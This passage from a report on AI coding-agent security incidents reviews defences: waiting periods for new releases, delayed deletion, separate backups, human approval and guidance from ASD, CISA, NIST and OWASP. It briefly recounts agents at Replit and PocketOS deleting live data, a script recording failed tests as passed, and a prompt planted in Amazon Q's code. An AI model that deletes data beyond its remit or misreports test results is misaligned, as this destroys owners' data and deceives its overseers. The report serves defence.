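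Organisations can apply the same idea to the tools they install. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends staged updates or a short waiting period for newly published packages. A team that waited a day before installing would have received the warning about Cline's altered release, which came after about eight hours. It would also have avoided the fake Claude Code extension, which was available for about 11 hours.

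Waiting before installing new releases delays security fixes as well as malware, so Thoughtworks suggests a faster route for urgent patches that someone has verified. A one-day wait is short compared with current practice, since a Verizon report cited by GitLab gives a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. But attackers sometimes exploit a new flaw within hours. They can also label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the faster route needs its own check of where the release came from.

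### Delayed deletion and separate backups

When a hosting company receives a deletion request, it can take the data out of use and wait a fixed period before erasing it, as Railway now does for requests from programs. Replit's users could already reverse a deletion, and The Stack reports that Lemkin did so within a couple of hours.

The delay protects data only if the agent can't cancel it. An agent with full control of the account may be able to empty the store of deleted data or shorten the delay. Backups need the same protection, so at least one copy needs to be in an account that none of the agent's credentials can open. PocketOS's ordinary backups weren't separated in this way.

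Keeping deleted data recoverable adds storage costs, and some companies have a legal duty to erase data by a certain date. The owner also has to notice the loss before the recovery period ends. If an agent deletes an archive at six on Friday evening, Railway's 48 hours end at six on Sunday evening, before most staff return to work. A longer period gives better protection and costs little extra for small databases, but a company with very large ones may have to reserve it for data it can't recreate.

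Neither measure would have helped the victims of Megalodon or the false extension, because the attackers stole credentials and other information rather than deleting data. For these victims, the equivalent of a working backup is a list of the credentials on each machine and a tested way to replace them quickly.

### Where human review could and could not have helped

Code review can stop a harmful change only if it happens before the change takes effect. It could have stopped the attack on Amazon Q, because the attacker's prompt was in the source code before Amazon built the release. It could also have stopped PromptMink's packages if the reviewer had also checked what those packages installed. In the Mythos 5 case, a maintainer did stop the malicious change.

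An attacker with a stolen publishing token can publish a release without going through code review. Cline's altered version never entered the repository, so its reviewers never saw it, and the same was true of the fake Claude Code extension. In these cases, a signature check, a record of where each release was built and a limit on who can publish would have helped more than another reviewer.

In other cases, code review comes too late. Several of hackerbot-claw's targets ran its code as soon as it opened a pull request, before anyone had decided whether to accept it. A maintainer could have rejected every one of those requests and still lost an access token. Code review also could not have stopped the agents at Replit and PocketOS, which sent their commands straight to live systems. A person whose approval was required before the command ran could have stopped these deletions, as a colleague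 might have done for Kiro. This is separate from code review, and the person needs to see what the command will delete.

People have limited attention, so a team gets more from it by saving it for decisions that ordinary software can't make. A program can reject an unknown account or an unsigned extension every time, but judging whether a new package makes sense or a deletion is intended takes someone who knows the purpose of the work. This doesn't settle how much routine code people should read, the part of Monperrus's proposal still in dispute.

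### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published joint guidance that covers most of these controls. Its American co-authors were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance recommends that organisations require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, including deleting critical records, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. It also recommends preventing agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record their actions. These measures address Forever Security's attacks, which relied on changed settings, and the script at Manji's company that recorded failed tests as passed.

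The guidance is more cautious than current industry practice. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to increase their independence in stages. Letting an agent deploy code to a live payment system would be hard to reconcile with that advice. However, the agencies accept approval by several agents for decisions with moderate stakes, and add a person when the stakes are high. Monperrus makes a similar distinction for code review.

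The agencies suggest giving agents reputation scores and lowering a score after unusual behaviour. This could recreate the problem that the other recommendations try to solve. If agents with high scores face fewer checks, an attacker who hijacks one will also face fewer checks until someone notices. Scores may help a security team decide what to examine first, but they are a poor reason to skip a check.

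The guidance is voluntary, and a disclaimer describes the material as general in nature. Two further American documents from October 2026 are also voluntary. The first is for companies that test advanced AI models and covers the isolated environments they use. It warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The second lists ten practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue agents, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

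The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the American government, is still working on how to identify AI agents. In February it released *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can do (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and in November Galluzzo (2026) was still presenting the feedback and next steps at a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. A company that wants to give its agents separate identities therefore has advice to follow, but no finished NIST standard written for agents.

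OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has one list for build pipelines and another for agents. The pipeline list dates from 2022, before coding agents were common, but it describes much of what went wrong in these cases. It includes poor handling of credentials and "poisoned pipeline execution", in which an attacker gets a pipeline to run hostile code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, argues that credentials underlie many of the other risks on the list. The cases support that view, since a poisoned pipeline does much less harm if it holds no credentials worth stealing.

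The list for agents followed in December 2025. Its first four risks are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and compromised supply chains. OWASP (2025) gives Amazon Q as an example of a misused tool, but by Amazon's account the agent never received the harmful prompt. The case fits the supply-chain risk better, and the build token that made it possible is covered by the older pipeline list. A team that used only the newer list might focus on the agent's behaviour and miss the pipeline that delivered the prompt. Both lists are voluntary, but a customer can require their use in a contract.

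CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies. In a November 2026 alert about attackers' use of AI agents, it cited a directive that, according to MeriTalk, concerns how quickly agencies install security updates and doesn't set rules for their own coding agents. CISA also published a four-year strategy on 26 October 2026 that includes the secure adoption of AI. It gave itself 180 days, until April 2027, to produce an implementation plan.
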